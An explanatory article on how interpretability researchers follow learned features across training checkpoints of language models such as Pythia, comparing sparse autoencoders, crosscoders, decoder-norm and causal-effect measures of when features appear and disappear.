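# Tracking lineages of learned features across training checkpoints

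## Features, checkpoints and what it means to follow a feature

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, compare checkpoints to see how internal parts such as features developed. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that is active on few inputs and stands for one recognisable pattern in them, such as an apostrophe or a reference to a court case. To follow a feature through training, a researcher has to decide which feature in a later checkpoint, if any, continues it. A chain of such continuations is a lineage. Nearly all of this work concerns language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text.

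### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer adds to the vector and leaves the old content in place:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

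Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already present at one position. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it for a given token are activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

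In language models, a single number in the activation vector seems rarely to have a meaning of its own, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore look for meaning in directions. On their account, if one feature is active with strength x₁ and another with strength x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the directions of the two features. In a familiar example from older work on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

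A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. To test whether a network would use these extra directions, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny one to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (mostly zero), it stored additional ones at other angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because reading off one feature picks up a faint false signal from its neighbours. Sparsity limits this interference, because features that are seldom active together seldom disturb each other. The network's nonlinear steps can also cut small false signals to zero.

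Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a toy network proves little about a real one, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and some concepts appear to lie along curved surfaces that no single direction captures. If superposition does occur, a new feature may change the directions of existing ones in the crowded space, so a change in a feature's direction doesn't necessarily mean that its meaning has changed.

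### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of feature directions, someone has to work backwards from the sums to the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, gave it this form:

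- encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)
- decoder: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, and f₁ to fₙ, the rows of the matrix M, are the dictionary's feature directions. The encoder measures how far x points along each direction, adds an adjustable offset b, and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. This gives the feature activations c. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to give x̂, the reconstructed vector. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises total feature activation, and α sets their relative weight.

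An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take activations of three numbers and a dictionary of four features, with b at zero:

f₁ = (1, 0, 0), f₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), f₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), f₄ = (−0.6, 0, −0.8)

For the activation x = (3, 1, 2), the encoder computes 3, 2.2, −0.4 and −3.4, and ReLU sets the last two to zero. The remaining two features reconstruct the vector as 3f₁ + 2.2f₂ = (3, 1.32, 1.76), with a squared error of 0.16. With α at 0.01, the activity penalty is 0.052, so the loss is 0.212. Training repeats this over a very large number of activations and adjusts M and b until the loss stops falling.

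Cunningham and colleagues fixed the length of every feature direction at 1. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making the activations any sparser. Many later designs use separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, and the "top-k" kind drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

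Feature 556 in one of their dictionaries, for example, fires almost entirely on apostrophes, with some weak activity on other punctuation. When the researchers removed it from the residual stream, the model's prediction of the token "s" suffered most, as expected for the apostrophe in "Anna's". The feature does not fire on every apostrophe. Two other features in their dictionaries cover the rest, one in forms like "we'll" and the other in forms like "don't". Whether English apostrophes amount to one feature or three therefore depends partly on the dictionary, and so does any count of features.

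### Training, checkpoints and the Pythia suite

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the network predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and a loss function measures how wrong the predictions were. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. This procedure, called gradient descent, changes only the weights directly, and features strengthen or fade as a result. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on a large general collection of text, before any tuning for a particular use. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

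Studying that by-product requires checkpoints, and few developers publish many of them. The main exception is Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Each training step processes about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), so a full run of 143,000 steps covers roughly 300 billion.

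Every Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. They include the untrained network at step 0, ten checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. In Biderman and colleagues' comparison of other public suites, the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in GPT-Neo, eight in BLOOM and two in OPT. All Pythia models were also trained on their data in the same order, and the developers released tools that reconstruct the exact contents of each batch. A researcher can therefore connect a change between two checkpoints with the text the model was trained on in between, and check whether the change recurs in a model of another size. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), a study of how weights are distributed during training, gives the range of sizes as its reason for preferring Pythia to BLOOM.

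Early checkpoints are the hardest to find for models other than Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows Pythia and a newer open model, OLMo-2-7B, but its OLMo checkpoints begin at step 150. On the paper's logarithmic time scale, the first 35 percent of a Pythia run is over by step 62.

Pythia also has a gap in its checkpoints, just after the dense early ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an earlier finding that, among 34 transformers, those with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. At Pythia's batch size, that stretch would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400, and it contains only one public checkpoint, at step 2,000. If Pythia models change on the same schedule, many of the changes in that stretch will look simultaneous. The models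 are also small by present standards, so a lineage found in Pythia is evidence about networks of at most 12 billion parameters.

### Why a feature has no automatic counterpart

Suppose a researcher trains one sparse autoencoder on the checkpoint at step 10,000 and another on the checkpoint at step 20,000. Feature 512 in each dictionary is the 512th row of a matrix, and the order of the rows depends on random starting values. The shared number is therefore no evidence that the two features are related.

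The dictionaries also differ in content, so sorting the rows would not be enough. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data and change only the seed that sets the random choices, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent and clear-cut features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a good deal. Even two dictionaries for the same checkpoint would therefore differ somewhat.

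The network's own representations may also change between checkpoints. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a suitable linear transformation to a model's word vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, would change every direction in the model without changing its behavior. Because a meaning is not tied to a fixed direction, a dictionary trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, so one cannot simply train a dictionary early and keep using it. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods for studying features over time mainly by how they solve this correspondence problem. Every lineage depends on a rule of identity, a test for when two features at different checkpoints count as the same one.

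### Three rules of identity

The most common rule counts two features as the same if their firing patterns agree, where a firing pattern is the record of how strongly a feature is active on each token of a fixed sample of text. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, pairs the features of neighbouring checkpoints one to one to maximise total similarity, and accepts only pairs with a similarity score r of at least 0.5. A crosscoder, an autoencoder that rebuilds several layers or checkpoints from one shared set of feature activations, builds the same rule into its design. Firing patterns have the advantage of not changing when the activation space is rotated, but they depend on the text sample, and a feature that fires on only a handful of tokens provides little data to compare.

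When matches are chained across checkpoints, a feature can pass the test at every step and still end up firing on mostly different tokens. For example, a feature that fires equally strongly on 100 tokens might exchange 45 of them for new ones between one checkpoint and the next and still pass. If it then exchanges 45 of the 55 remaining original tokens, it passes again, but the last feature in the chain shares only ten tokens with the first.

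Under another rule, two features are the same if their decoder directions, the vectors they add to the rebuilt activation, point nearly the same way. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This rule needs no text sample, but it relies on the network's internal coordinates staying the same between checkpoints.

The third candidate is causal role, which treats two features as the same if removing or strengthening them changes the network's output in the same way. Of the candidates, this one most directly captures what a feature does, and Barez and colleagues make causal relevance part of their definition of a feature. Testing for it is laborious, and the results can mislead when a network computes the same thing in several places, because removing one copy then has little effect. No widely used study builds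 lineages on this rule alone. The closest is *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses a crosscoder to match features by firing pattern and then scores how much of each feature's causal effect belongs to each checkpoint.

Matching features by firing pattern, direction or causal role can give different answers, as an invented example shows. At step 10,000, feature 512 fires on possessive apostrophes, and removing it makes the network less likely to predict "s". At step 20,000, the new dictionary has a feature 87 that fires on the same apostrophes, but its direction is almost perpendicular to the old one, and removing it changes nothing because other components now produce the "s" prediction. The new dictionary also has a feature 1,340 that points almost exactly where feature 512 pointed but fires on closing quotation marks. If we match by firing pattern, feature 512 has become feature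 87 and its direction has drifted. If we match by direction, it has become feature 1,340 and its meaning has changed, while matching by causal role finds no successor.

At least part of this picture holds in real networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a crosscoder with one million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was tuned from. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the alignment was very low or even negative, though the firing-pattern rule counts each of them as a single feature. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, which would make the causal role different too, but they did not investigate this in depth. The rules therefore agree for most features, at least between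 two closely related models. Early pretraining is a harder test because the network changes far more during it.

### Development, selection or measurement error

A chart of lineages over a training run shows features appearing, lasting for a while and vanishing. This pattern could reflect development, in which a network's parts form in an order set by the data and the task, as an embryo's do. It could reflect selection, if features vary in ways that affect how fast they multiply and pass those differences on. It could also reflect measurement error, if many of the births and deaths come from an unstable dictionary or from a similarity score that falls just below a cutoff, say from 0.51 to 0.49. Researchers already draw on more than one of these ideas. Kendiukhov compares the study of training to embryology and, in the same passage, asks which other circuits a circuit competed with and replaced.

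Some arguments about AI suppose that drives (tendencies to pursue some end) inside a network could be selected for how well they survive training. This can only happen if parts of a network undergo selection, and features are parts whose histories researchers can already record.

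## Crosscoders that share one dictionary across checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints it covers, so feature 512 at step 10,000 and feature 512 at step 20,000 are the same feature by construction. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to follow features through the layers of a network and to compare related models. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to the checkpoints of a single training run, to their knowledge for the first time.

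### One list of features for 32 checkpoints

Ge and colleagues run the same text through 32 checkpoints of a model and record the activation vector that each one produces at a chosen layer. Every token therefore yields 32 vectors, which the crosscoder handles as follows:

- encoder: f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E₃₂a₃₂ + b)
- decoder, for each checkpoint t: âₜ = Dₜf + dₜ

Here aₜ is the activation vector at checkpoint t, Eₜ and Dₜ are that checkpoint's encoder and decoder matrices, b and dₜ are offsets, and σ sets weak activations to zero. The encoder adds the contributions of all 32 checkpoints before applying σ, so it produces a single list of feature activations, f. Each decoder then rebuilds its checkpoint's activation vector from f.

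A feature in a crosscoder has one firing pattern and 32 decoder vectors, one per checkpoint. The vectors can change direction and length between checkpoints while the firing pattern stays almost fixed, so a crosscoder lineage can't drift the way a chain of pairwise matches can. However, a feature's activation on a token at step 100 depends partly on how the network represents that token at step 143,000. If a real feature gradually changes what it responds to, the crosscoder has to average over the change or spread it over several dictionary entries.

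Training minimises this loss for each token:

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖)

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over checkpoints. In the second part, Dₜ,ᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ is its length, the decoder norm. The function Ω turns the feature's contribution at that checkpoint into a penalty, which λ weights. In the original design by Lindsey and colleagues, the penalty is the product of activation and norm. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off, so it is only slightly larger for a strong contribution than for a moderate one, and they add another penalty for features that fire very often.

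The penalty applies to the product of a feature's activation and its decoder length. If it applied to activations alone, training could lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing every direction's length, but that wouldn't work here because researchers want to track the length at each checkpoint.

A hypothetical example shows how the loss sets the decoder norm at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature is active with strength 2 on some token, and the penalty is λ times the product of that strength and the decoder norm n, with λ = 0.3. At a late checkpoint, the activation vector has a component of length 2 along the feature's direction. The decoder contributes 2n, so the checkpoint adds (2 − 2n)² + 0.6n to the loss, which is smallest at n = 0.925. At an early checkpoint, the component is missing, so the checkpoint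 adds (2n)² + 0.6n, which is smallest at n = 0. Real training averages over many tokens, but the penalty has the same effect. It can also push the norm to 0 for a feature that is present but weak, which makes the feature seem to form later than it did.

### The gate

The full design has one more part. If the feature activations were completely shared, a feature that fired on a token would fire on it at all 32 checkpoints, including those from before the feature existed. Ge and colleagues therefore let each checkpoint switch the feature on or off separately. Writing zᵢ for the encoder's summed output for feature i, and θᵢ for a threshold that the crosscoder learns:

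fₜ,ᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ · ‖Dₜ,ᵢ‖ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

With zᵢ at 2 and a threshold of 0.1, the feature is on at a checkpoint where its norm is 0.9, because the product is 1.8, and off where its norm is 0.03, because the product is 0.06. The feature's strength zᵢ is the same at all checkpoints, and only whether the feature is on varies.

The gate also lets a feature with a small norm fire on tokens where zᵢ is very large, which keeps it from dying permanently at that checkpoint. As a side effect, absent features keep small positive norms, so dating a feature's birth or death from its norm requires choosing a cutoff.

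### Decoder norm as a measure of presence

A long decoder vector increases the training penalty, so it stays long only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Ge and colleagues conclude that the decoder norm at a checkpoint reflects how strongly the feature is present there. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier interpreted the norms this way when they compared each feature's norms in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Of the million features, between four and five thousand were in each exclusive group.

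To test whether decoder norms track a feature's presence across checkpoints, Ge and colleagues trained probes at every checkpoint for the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a checkpoint's activation vector whether a given feature is active on the token. It should do badly if the feature is absent at that checkpoint. The correlation between a feature's probe errors and its decoder norms averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across features. When a feature's norm was high at a checkpoint, the activations there nearly always separated the tokens on which the feature fired from the rest.

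This is good evidence because the probe never uses the decoder, but it has limits. The labels come from the crosscoder's own shared activations, so the test assumes that the feature is a sensible unit. The dictionary was also a sixteenth the size of the 98,304-feature dictionary used for the main Pythia-160M results. And a probe detects information in the activations whether or not the network uses it.

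The correlation concerns the rise and fall of each feature's norm, which is the only part of a norm trajectory with a clear meaning. *Learning to Read Out*, which fits the same kind of crosscoder to a model's weights, points out that multiplying a feature's activations by a constant and dividing all its decoders by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The cost and the gate don't change either, because they depend only on the product of activation and decoder. So if a feature's norm falls from 0.8 at step 5,000 to 0.4 at step 50,000, its contribution has halved, but the same difference between two features' norms means very little.

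Ge and colleagues also considered whether the crosscoder might merge unrelated features into one. They argue that training discourages this, because a merged feature would add noise to the reconstruction whenever only one of its two parts fired. Separate autoencoders trained at each checkpoint reconstructed the activations about as well as the crosscoder, with about as many active features, so sharing a dictionary seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

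### Features from initialisation and features from step 1,000

The main crosscoders cover a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. These are all 20 public checkpoints before step 10,000, four between steps 14,000 and 34,000, and eight between steps 47,000 and 143,000.

Most features follow one of two courses. Initialisation features, which follow the first, are already present in the untrained network. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decay slowly. A random network can contain features because it turns the same token into much the same vector every time, which is enough for a direction to pick that token out. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, where features tend to respond to single tokens, most are initialisation features.

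Emergent features begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later steps. Some appear abruptly, while others grow over many steps. Because of the gap in Pythia's early checkpoints, they could have begun to form anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000.

Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in two Pythia-160M runs with other seeds, when they used a different text collection for the crosscoder, and when they used half as many checkpoints. But the Pythia runs share a training schedule, in which the learning rate climbs until step 1,430, so their agreement doesn't show whether the pattern depends on that schedule or is more general. Emergent features also rose around step 1,000 in a GPT-2 model from Stanford, which had its own training recipe.

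In that GPT-2 model, however, the initialisation features peaked later. Ge and colleagues trace this to the vectors that encode each token's position, which are very large early in GPT-2's training. Because they scale all activations to the same average size, these large vectors reduce the norms of everything else. A feature's norm can therefore rise because some other part of the activation shrank.

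If so few features form before step 1,000, something else must explain why the loss falls so quickly in that period. Ge and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs. Both differences levelled off early, at about the time the loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. This suggests that the network learns token frequencies first and then builds sparse features.

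Ge and colleagues also measured how much of the activation space the features occupy. A feature's share is ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)², where wᵢ is its decoder vector and ŵᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, and two identical features have a share of one half each. The total fell towards the turning point and then rose, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They infer that the initialisation features become compressed to make room for the emergent ones. The timing fits that explanation, but the size of the total depends on the dictionary, since the smaller dictionary for Pythia-6.9B accounted for a smaller part of the space.

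Most features' decoder directions also change at step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to what they were before. After that they rotate slowly, and at the end of training they still resemble the directions they had just after the change. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so a clear resemblance that lasts for most of training is very unlikely to be chance.

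The sharp turn is harder to interpret because the measurement includes emergent features, whose decoder vectors are very short before step 1,000. A small update can greatly change the direction of a short vector, so some of the apparent rotation may come from features that hadn't formed yet. Even so, a rule that identified features by direction would break a lineage at this step, whereas the crosscoder continues it.

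Later features are somewhat more complex, but the link is weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single specific token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated with the step at which a feature's norm peaked at r = 0.309 (p = 0.002), so timing and complexity share about a tenth of their variance (r² = 0.095). Claude also based each rating on the ten text samples that activated the feature most strongly, which may misrepresent what the feature does at lower strengths.

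Well-known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B arise in a clearer order. Features that respond to the preceding token arise at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it earlier in the text, mostly arise between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features tied to a particular kind of context mostly arise in the same period.

### What a lifetime "above 60% of snapshots" means

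Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and report that most emergent features last for more than 60 percent of the snapshots. It would be natural to take this as 60 percent of training. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints fall in the first 10,000 steps, so the two measures differ greatly:

| Feature above the cutoff | Checkpoints (of 32) | Share of checkpoints | Share of training steps |
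|---|---|---|---|
| from step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| from step 2,000 to the end | 20 | 63% | 99% |
| from step 3,000 to the end | 19 | 59% | 98% |
| from step 14,000 to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| from step 47,000 to the end | 8 | 25% | 67% |
| from step 0 to step 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |

A feature that first appears at step 1,000 can have a lifetime of at most 66 percent. To exceed 60 percent, it can be absent from only one of the 21 remaining checkpoints, so the result means that most emergent features appear early and last almost to the end of training, longer than "60 percent" suggests. A feature that first appears at step 14,000 and never disappears has a lifetime of only 38 percent, so a low lifetime doesn't show that a feature disappeared early.

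The definition of a feature's lifetime counts checkpoints without requiring them to be consecutive, so a feature could vanish and return within one lifetime. The formula applies the cutoff of 0.3 to the raw norm, whose scale is arbitrary, although the published charts rescale each feature's norms to a maximum of 1. The late checkpoints are nearly 14,000 steps apart, so they cannot reveal a feature that appeared and disappeared between two of them.

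The crosscoder can also split one long-lived feature into several short-lived ones. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 in the largest Pythia-160M dictionary all fire on long passages with repeated text, but each exists only during its own continuous stretch of training, which starts and ends abruptly. Ge and colleagues searched dictionaries of different sizes for features pointing in a similar direction. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active, but larger dictionaries divided the training run among more features.

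They describe such cases as rare and found them mostly among features that fire often. They suspect that the firing pattern shifts slightly during training, and that a large dictionary has room to give each version its own entry. In the example, a list of births and deaths would contain three lineages, but someone reading the text samples would probably see one concept that persisted and became more refined.

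### Features that take turns in subject-verb agreement

To connect features with behavior, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with "teachers" rather than with the nearer, singular noun "desk". They paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. A feature's attribution score estimates how much the feature contributes to the choice of the right verb. The score is the difference between the feature's activations on the two versions, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the right verb with respect to that activation. Because the gradient can vary between the two activations, the researchers averaged it over ten points between them.

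Of the main contributors, features 18341 and 47045 emerge first, and both fire on plural nouns. Feature 68813 marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". Features 50159 and 69636 both fire where such a phrase ends, but 69636 does so more accurately. Features 68813, 50159 and 69636 each make the largest contribution at different points in training.

Removing a few tens of the top features destroyed the model's performance on agreement, and keeping only those features restored it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. The method did less well with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Removing the top features hurt performance there, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

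The sequence looks like one component replacing another, and Ge and colleagues describe it as the circuit evolving through successive components. Their data establish the order of events, but not that the rise of feature 69636 caused the decline of feature 50159. Testing that would require an experiment that suppressed one of them. The two features function so similarly that they could also be another case of one concept with two dictionary entries.

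### Relative Indirect Effects

*Crosscoding Through Time* starts from a task, whereas Ge and colleagues start from the whole dictionary. The paper trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, each covering only two or three checkpoints. It used checkpoints where the model's accuracy on agreement tests jumped or its activations changed markedly. For Pythia, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 at two million tokens a step. Accuracy rises from near chance to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the interval from 1 to 4 billion tokens spans the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

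The method measures presence by causal effect. For a sentence opening such as "The octopi", it compares a right continuation ("have") with a wrong one ("has"), and calculates:

- m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)
- indirect effect: IE = m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature intact
- Relative Indirect Effect at checkpoint c: RelIE = |IE at c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

A positive IE means the model leans more towards the wrong answer without the feature, so the feature was helping. The three RelIE values add up to 1 and give each checkpoint's share of the feature's causal importance. With two checkpoints, the researchers report only the second one's share, so 0 means the feature matters only at the first checkpoint and 1 means it matters only at the second.

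In an invented example, the model at the second checkpoint gives "have" a probability of 0.30 and "has" 0.10, so m = log(0.10/0.30) = −1.099. Removing a feature changes the probabilities to 0.24 and 0.12, so m = log(0.12/0.24) = −0.693. The indirect effect is the difference, 0.405. If the effect is 0 at the first checkpoint and −0.135 at the third, the absolute values add up to 0.54, and RelIE is (0, 0.75, 0.25).

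In this example, the feature's effect at the third checkpoint is negative, meaning that it works against the right answer, yet RelIE still assigns that checkpoint a quarter of the feature's importance. Such reversals occur in practice. In OLMo, one group of features ranks among the five highest effects at 4 billion tokens and among the five lowest at 3 trillion. RelIE also does not show the size of the effects, since effects of 0.2 and 0.6 produce the same shares as effects of 2 and 6. Results that give these shares therefore need to include the raw effects as well.

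Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects with averaged gradients, much as Ge and colleagues do. They then select the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, and annotators describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. The annotators don't see the RelIE values, which reduces the risk that they find abstract meanings in late features because they expect to.

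### Emergence, maintenance and discontinuation

In the three-checkpoint comparison for Pythia, a feature that fires on prepositions has a RelIE of (0.00, 0.01, 0.99) at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for nouns derived from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance", has (0.00, 0.18, 0.82). Both features emerge even though the model's accuracy hardly changes after 4 billion tokens, so the network continued to develop in ways that the test scores didn't reflect.

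The clearest example of maintenance is a BLOOM feature that fires on relative pronouns in several languages ("that", "who", the Spanish "que"). Its shares are almost equal at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens (0.35, 0.32, 0.32). In Pythia, a feature for singular nouns after "This" also has fairly level shares (0.32, 0.43, 0.25).

Discontinued features can lose their importance gradually or almost entirely. Pythia's feature for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", declines gradually, at (0.53, 0.33, 0.15). Its feature 8318, for regular plural nouns, has (0.00, 0.99, 0.01), so it was important at 4 billion tokens and almost irrelevant by the end. A feature's decline on this measure needn't mean that the model has lost an ability. Pythia's agreement accuracy held, so it had not stopped recognising plurals. Feature 8318 was presumably replaced by features like the one for plural nouns in technical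 writing, which matters only at the end.

Some features fit none of these descriptions. The feature for "man" has a RelIE of (0.52, 0.01, 0.46), and the one for "woman" has (0.55, 0.10, 0.34). Judged by causal effect, the "man" feature disappears between step 512 and step 2,000 and then comes back. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that few features have this pattern and that most of them are hard to interpret.

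Overall, the studied features move from particular tokens and word endings towards grammatical categories. BLOOM also moves from features for single languages towards shared ones. After 6 billion training tokens, it has a feature for main verbs only in English, while by 341 billion the most important agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlap much more. Hindi shares fewer of them, possibly because it makes up only about 2 percent of the training text or because its verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject.

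These results cover only a small part of each dictionary, which the researchers selected for its effect on agreement. The crosscoder also reconstructs the most trained checkpoint least well. When the researchers replaced Pythia's activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions, the model's loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore misses more of what the finished model uses, possibly including other late features. Comparisons of two checkpoints add detail, but each crosscoder has its own dictionary, so joining them into a longer lineage would require matching features across dictionaries, which crosscoders were meant to avoid.

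### Presence by norm and presence by effect

Decoder norm and causal effect can give different answers about when a feature is present. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares them directly. The researchers took the ten most important features for each agreement test, removed them one at a time at both checkpoints of a pair, and recorded which checkpoint each removal damaged more. They then checked how well this was predicted by RelIE and by the second checkpoint's share of the feature's total decoder norm.

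For Pythia, the rank correlation with the damage averaged 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for the norm. For OLMo, it averaged 0.952 and 0.843. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the same damage that the test measures, and the researchers had used it to choose the features. The norm's high correlation may be more informative, since the norm uses no information about the task. In the comparison of OLMo checkpoints at 4 and 33 billion tokens, the norm was even slightly ahead, at 0.941 against 0.915.

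The norm did worst at the start of training, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens in Pythia, where its correlation averaged 0.710 across four tests and was only 0.316 in one of them. With ten features per test, a single low value is weak evidence. Still, the first features form during this period, so births dated by norm here are the least certain guide to when a feature begins to matter.

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the measures diverge. The study broke down the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints each, using older mathematical methods instead of sparse autoencoders, and then searched for a small set of components that would serve a given purpose. The typical model had to keep 73.0 percent of the available components to rebuild the activations.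 It needed only 6.6 percent to preserve its predictions, with a loss of 0.80 percentage points of accuracy. The exact percentages depend on how heavily the search penalised extra components, which Bernas and colleagues held constant.

They attribute this to later layers amplifying some directions and ignoring others. For small errors, the change in the model's predictions is roughly half the squared reconstruction error multiplied by the network's sensitivity in the direction of the error. Of these two factors, a crosscoder's loss includes only the reconstruction error, so a feature that the rest of the network ignores can have a longer decoder than one on which a prediction depends.

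A feature is therefore born by norm when the network represents a pattern strongly enough for the crosscoder to record it, and born by effect when some output starts to depend on it. The norm suits a survey of all features, while the causal measure suits a question about one ability. The causal result can change with the task, since a feature that no longer affects agreement may still be useful for something else. Gradient descent responds to a feature's contribution to the loss over all the training text, which neither the decoder norm nor an effect on agreement sentences measures.

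## A separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint

A crosscoder learns from all its checkpoints at once, so adding another means retraining it from the start. With a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, a researcher can extend the series at any time, even while the language model is still training. The difficulty is linking features across the autoencoders' dictionaries. One option is a warm start, which initializes each dictionary with a copy of the previous one, so that entry 512 at one checkpoint develops from entry 512 at the checkpoint before. The alternative is to train every dictionary from scratch and look for matching features afterwards.

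### Starting each dictionary from the last

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, call their warm-start method SAE-Track. It works like this:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the first checkpoint, where the language model is still untrained.
2. Copy its weights into a new autoencoder and continue training on activations from the next checkpoint.
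3. Repeat this up to the last checkpoint, treating entry i of every dictionary as the same feature.

Copying saves a lot of computation. In the main example, which follows an early layer of Pythia-410M, the first dictionary trains on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. The schedule lists 57 checkpoints, so the whole series needs about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every dictionary trained on 300 million.

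Xu and colleagues justify the warm start with a bound on how fast activations can change. If the gradient is never longer than G, a training step with learning rate η moves the weights by at most ηG. If the activations move at most L times as far as the weights, that step changes an activation vector by at most ηLG. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which raises the bound to 1,000ηLG. Late in training, SAE-Track uses only every fifth checkpoint, which raises it to 5,000ηLG. The bound doesn't show whether such a change is small compared with the distance between neighbouring features.

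As a check, the researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder from scratch on the last checkpoint. Its loss, explained variance, and number of active features per token were similar to those of SAE-Track's final dictionary. So a warm start produces a good dictionary, though this comparison can't show whether each entry kept its identity across checkpoints.

### Features for tokens and features for concepts

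Xu and colleagues distinguish two types of feature by the texts that activate them most. A token-level feature responds mainly to one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature responds to several tokens with related meanings. One such feature fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which relate to user authentication.

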